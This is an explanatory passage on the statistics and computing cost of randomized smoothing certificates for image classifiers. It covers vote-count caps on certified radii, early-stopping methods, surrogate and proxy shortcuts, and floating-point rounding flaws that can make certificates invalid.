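The other part arises because the theorem allows the base classifier to switch labels abruptly. A network's predicted probability for a class changes at a limited rate, and a defender can use that limit by averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose σ is 0.12 and the probability can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. It then needs a distance of at least 0.25 to fall from 1 to 0. If the average probability is 0.9, the smoothed boundary is at least 0.18 away, compared with 0.15 under the standard theorem.

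Delattre and colleagues searched near each image for the steepest change in a real network's output. They compared the results with an upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The LiResNet network is designed to keep that product small.

| Network | Noise level in training | Estimated local constant | Product of the layers' constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
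| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10^10 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10^9 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10^11 |

Training on noise makes both networks much smoother around ordinary images, but the standard certificate doesn't account for this. When Delattre and colleagues adjusted the radii of a LiResNet on CIFAR-10 using estimated local constants, the resulting accuracy was closer to the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. They acknowledge that the attack didn't target the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably too high and the real gap smaller than it appears.

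The adjusted radii are also estimates, because a search can miss the steepest change. A certificate would need a proved limit on how steep that change can be. For LiResNet, the product of 6 is close to the estimate of 4.8 and could in principle provide one. For an ordinary ResNet-110, a limit of 10 billion is in practice the same as allowing an abrupt switch, so the certified radius doesn't change.

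## How much computing does a certificate need, and when can it be wrong?

Every certified radius from smoothing depends on a finite number of votes, and that number limits the radius even when all the votes agree.

### How the number of votes caps the radius

A label with true probability p wins all of n votes with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is therefore the value of p at which pⁿ equals the permitted failure probability α, and the largest possible radius is

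R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001 and n = 1,000, α^(1/n) is 0.9931 and Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46. No image can get a radius above 2.46σ from 1,000 votes, even if the base classifier returns the same label everywhere.

| Votes, all for one label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
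| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

A million votes would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. A defender who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise instead, which reduces accuracy as described in the previous section.

Certifying a small radius takes few votes. If every vote agrees, 40 are enough for a radius of σ, 301 for 2σ and 5,114 for 3σ, but about 218,000 are needed for 4σ.

### Predicting and certifying

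Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics processor (GPU). Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set at this rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about nine weeks on one card.

Predicting a label takes far less computing than certifying it. At the same speed, 1,000 votes take about 1.1 seconds and 100 votes about 0.1 seconds, and either number is enough to label most ordinary images.

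A working system may need only the prediction. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker moves it by 0.3, the smoothed classifier keeps its label whether or not anyone calculates a radius for the attacked image. The defender can certify a benchmark once, to learn how many images are robust, and only run predictions after that. Certifying each incoming image is useful when the system has to treat images with small radii differently, such as by sending them to a person.

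A denoiser adds computation because it must process every noisy copy. At the speed Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured for one-step diffusion denoising, the full validation set would take about 21,000 hours. Newer hardware helps, but certificates that also measure gradients are still slow. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies numerical predictions instead of labels, reports 5 to 10 seconds per certificate with 10,000 samples on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Most of that time went on sampling.

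Shrinking the base classifier, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, also saves time. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that this changes the model, so the old guarantees may no longer hold. The smoothing theorem also applies to the smaller network, but the defender has to certify it again.

### Stopping early

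Often the defender only needs to know whether the radius reaches a chosen value. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a lower bound on pA above 0.841. Getting 95 votes out of 100 is enough to establish that bound, so continuing to 100,000 samples is unnecessary.

However, the defender can't recalculate the ordinary bound after every vote and stop once it is high enough. The bound's failure probability applies to a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If an image's true vote share is exactly at the threshold, a defender who keeps sampling indefinitely will almost certainly see a false pass eventually.

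A simple remedy is to allow only a few checks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure with a fixed number of stages, each using many more fresh noisy copies than the last. At each stage, the procedure certifies the chosen radius, stops if success looks unlikely, or continues to the next stage. For radii chosen in advance, the paper reports that this cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55.

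A confidence sequence removes the need for fixed stages. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the defender can check the bound after every vote. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses such sequences to draw just enough samples for each image, and proves that this number is within a constant factor of the minimum.

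Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, use a related tool called an e-process. A simple e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that pA is at most some threshold t:

1. Choose a guess q for the true vote share, above t, and start with a score of 1.
2. For each vote for the label, multiply the score by q/t. For each other vote, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − t).
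3. Reject the claim, and so certify the radius, if the score ever reaches 1/α.

If the claim is true, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With t = 0.841, q = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the score reaches 1,000 after 43 unanimous votes, or after 61 votes if one is for another label. A poor guess for q means more votes are needed but doesn't invalidate the result. Cullen and colleagues therefore train a small network to supply a starting guess for each image, and report a 20-fold reduction in samples with similar certified performance.

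They present this as a route to real-time certification. On Cohen and colleagues' 2019 hardware, certifying an ImageNet image would still take about 5.5 seconds after a 20-fold reduction, which is too slow for a camera on a moving car. Faster processors, or several working in parallel, could make certification fast enough for some uses.

All these methods guarantee that, for each image, the chance of a false certificate is at most α.

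The savings shrink when the defender wants nearly the full radius. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* sets the sample size for each input so that the radius falls by no more than a chosen amount. At σ = 0.5, for example, cutting the sample from 100,000 votes to 10,000 lowers the radius only from about 0.63 to 0.61 when 90% of the votes agree, but from 1.91 to 1.60 when the vote is unanimous. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, two adaptive methods with a tight tolerance still used 5,883 and 7,281 of the 10,000 votes on average.

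### Replacing the votes with a calculation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that avoids most sampling by treating the network as linear near the image and calculating how the noise spreads through it. The paper reports that certification became almost ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. It describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a strict guarantee for every input would also need a proven limit on the approximation error, because smoothing noise reaches far from the image, where a real network is not linear.

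RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the vote. This surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and only its final part is retrained:

1. Run many noisy copies of each training image through the base classifier and record the share of votes for each label.
2. Train the surrogate to predict these shares from the clean image.
3. On a separate set of calibration images, measure how far the surrogate's top share exceeds a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true one.
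4. Choose an allowance δ that covers this excess for most of the calibration images.
5. For each new image, run the surrogate once. If its top share is q, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), provided that q − δ is above one half.

In the main test, the allowance had to cover about 75% of the calibration images, and Park and colleagues gave ordinary smoothing the same permitted failure rate of 25%. RRISE certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images with the correct label and some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 votes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 27.4% and 28.0%. Because these percentages count any positive radius, they reveal little about large radii, where subtracting δ matters more. If δ were 0.05, no radius could exceed 1.64σ.

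Recording the votes and training the surrogate also take computation. RRISE saved enough computation to make up for this after between 50,000 and 100,000 queries when compared with ordinary smoothing with 10,000 votes, and after about 200,000 when compared with the adaptive methods on CIFAR-10.

In the main test, the lower bound holds with probability at least 75% for an image drawn from the same source as the calibration images. This probability is an average over such images, so the bound may fail much more often for some kinds of image than for others. Lowering the permitted failure rate requires a larger δ, which gives smaller radii.

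A more serious problem arises under attack, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier but the system returns the surrogate's label. An attacked image does not come from the same source as the calibration images, so nothing guarantees that the surrogate agrees with the smoothed classifier on it. Park and colleagues mention that a change in the incoming images may require recalibration, but an attacker can deliberately choose images that the surrogate mislabels.

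### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with attacked inputs directly. Its method, ProxC, uses a quick test called a proxy to decide whether to trust a prediction. For example, a proxy might add noise to the image once, run the network and accept the prediction if the highest score is above a threshold λ.

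The method has to limit false approvals, in which the proxy accepts a label that an attack has changed. An attack within radius r can change the smoothed label only if the original image has no valid certificate at r. The defender can therefore run the full certificate on a small set of clean calibration images and choose λ so that the proxy rarely accepts an image that the full certificate rejects.

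This has to remain true after the attacker moves the image. Because the proxy sees a noisy copy, its chance of accepting changes slowly with the image, by the same theorem that limits the vote. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of length 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the defender can aim for a rate on clean images of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%

Only the original image has to resemble the calibration images. The attacked version can be anything within the radius.

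The table gives results for a ResNet on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, with a false-approval limit of 5%. The certified share includes images with the wrong label.

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | For every image | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | On average | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | On average | 72.4% | 829 |

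The proxy takes one run. The other 50 runs in the second row are votes that choose the label, so total computing falls about 39-fold. With the fallback, it falls only 2.4-fold. The fallback can certify more images than ordinary smoothing because it accepts some that the full certificate would reject.

The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all incoming images, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy accepts 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The errors could also fall mainly on one class, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, class or group. The share of false approvals may exceed 5% for a particular calibration set, because the limit is also an average over possible calibration sets.

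This may be acceptable for a service that sorts millions of holiday photographs, but it is much less suitable when an attacker can pick the image, because they will pick one on which the proxy fails.

### Statistical errors over many queries

Even an ordinary certificate has a permitted chance of error, α. With α = 0.001, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 invalid lower bounds on average. When a bound is invalid, there may still be no adversarial image within the radius, since the real decision boundary may be further away, but the proof no longer rules one out.

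A defender who wants a 99.9% probability that all the certificates in a set are valid together can divide α by the number of images. For 50,000 images with 100,000 votes each, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.57σ. Keeping it at 3.81σ would take about 2.6 times as many votes. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which applies similar statistics to decisions about which parts of a network matter, finds that covering 3,840 decisions at once only about doubles the number of samples needed.

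The chance of error is harder to control when queries are repeated. If a bound failed exactly one time in a thousand, an attacker who submitted the same image 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. A service that runs indefinitely has to give later queries a smaller share of the permitted error, or limit how often anyone can repeat a query.

The calculation also assumes that the noisy copies are independent, that the attacker can't predict the noise, and that the base classifier doesn't remember earlier inputs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a program that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards, so a vote taken during the first million calls is unanimous but doesn't predict later votes. The calculation is also invalid if it uses only the votes that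 pass a confidence filter, an error that Khilji and colleagues found in released software.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. A calculated radius can therefore be slightly larger than the true one.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial inputs in this gap. For a linear classifier, they moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by the calculated radius, then tried many nearby floating-point numbers, looking for one that changed the label without exceeding that radius. When they measured distances with ordinary software, the search succeeded for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers. It also succeeded for up to 23% of handwritten digits with a trained linear classifier and up to 15%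 with a neural network whose radii came from a well-known verification program. Some attacks still succeeded, though fewer, under a stricter measurement that allowed for rounding in the distance itself.

Most of these violations are tiny, and some appear only in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues found cases where even a margin of 0.1 was too small. They instead use interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at every step, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The defender then reports the lower limit on the radius.

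Rounding causes a different problem for smoothing, and it can make a radius wrong by a large amount. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, but rounding can leave a trace of which image a copy came from. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Noise that takes 1.234 to about 0.057 must be close to −1.177, so it has only three decimal places, and the result can be 0.057 or 0.058 but not 0.05678. Adding noise to zero can produce 0.05678. A classifier can therefore tell many of the copies apart by their last digits, even though their distributions overlap in exact arithmetic.

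Voráček and Hein used floating-point rounding to build a one-line classifier for a single pixel value. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and returns label 1 if the result exactly equals the input, and 0 otherwise. At 210/255, all 100,000 noisy copies (σ = 0.5) were labelled 1. A cautious statistical bound then certified a radius of 1.26, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound would have given 1.9. Both radii are wrong, because the smoothed label changes to 0 at an input of 0, which is 0.82 away and where 46% of the noisy copies were labelled 1.

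The trick also works on whole images. At σ = 1, a classifier built around one CIFAR-10 image had a certified radius of 3.81. Raising 512 randomly chosen pixel values by one brightness level, a change of less than 0.09 in L2 distance, reduced the vote to 20% or less. Voráček and Hein then built a two-class classifier that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

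A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary network and use it only on a known set of test images. Voráček and Hein compare this to car manufacturers building vehicles that detected emissions tests. There is no evidence that ordinary networks make such errors by accident. Voráček and Hein's repair changed the certificates very little for the networks they tested.

The repair changes how the defender draws the noisy copies so that the proof holds in floating-point arithmetic. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips and adds essentially no time for ordinary images, whose pixel values have 256 possible levels. An auditor who accepts smoothing certificates from someone else therefore has little reason not to require it.
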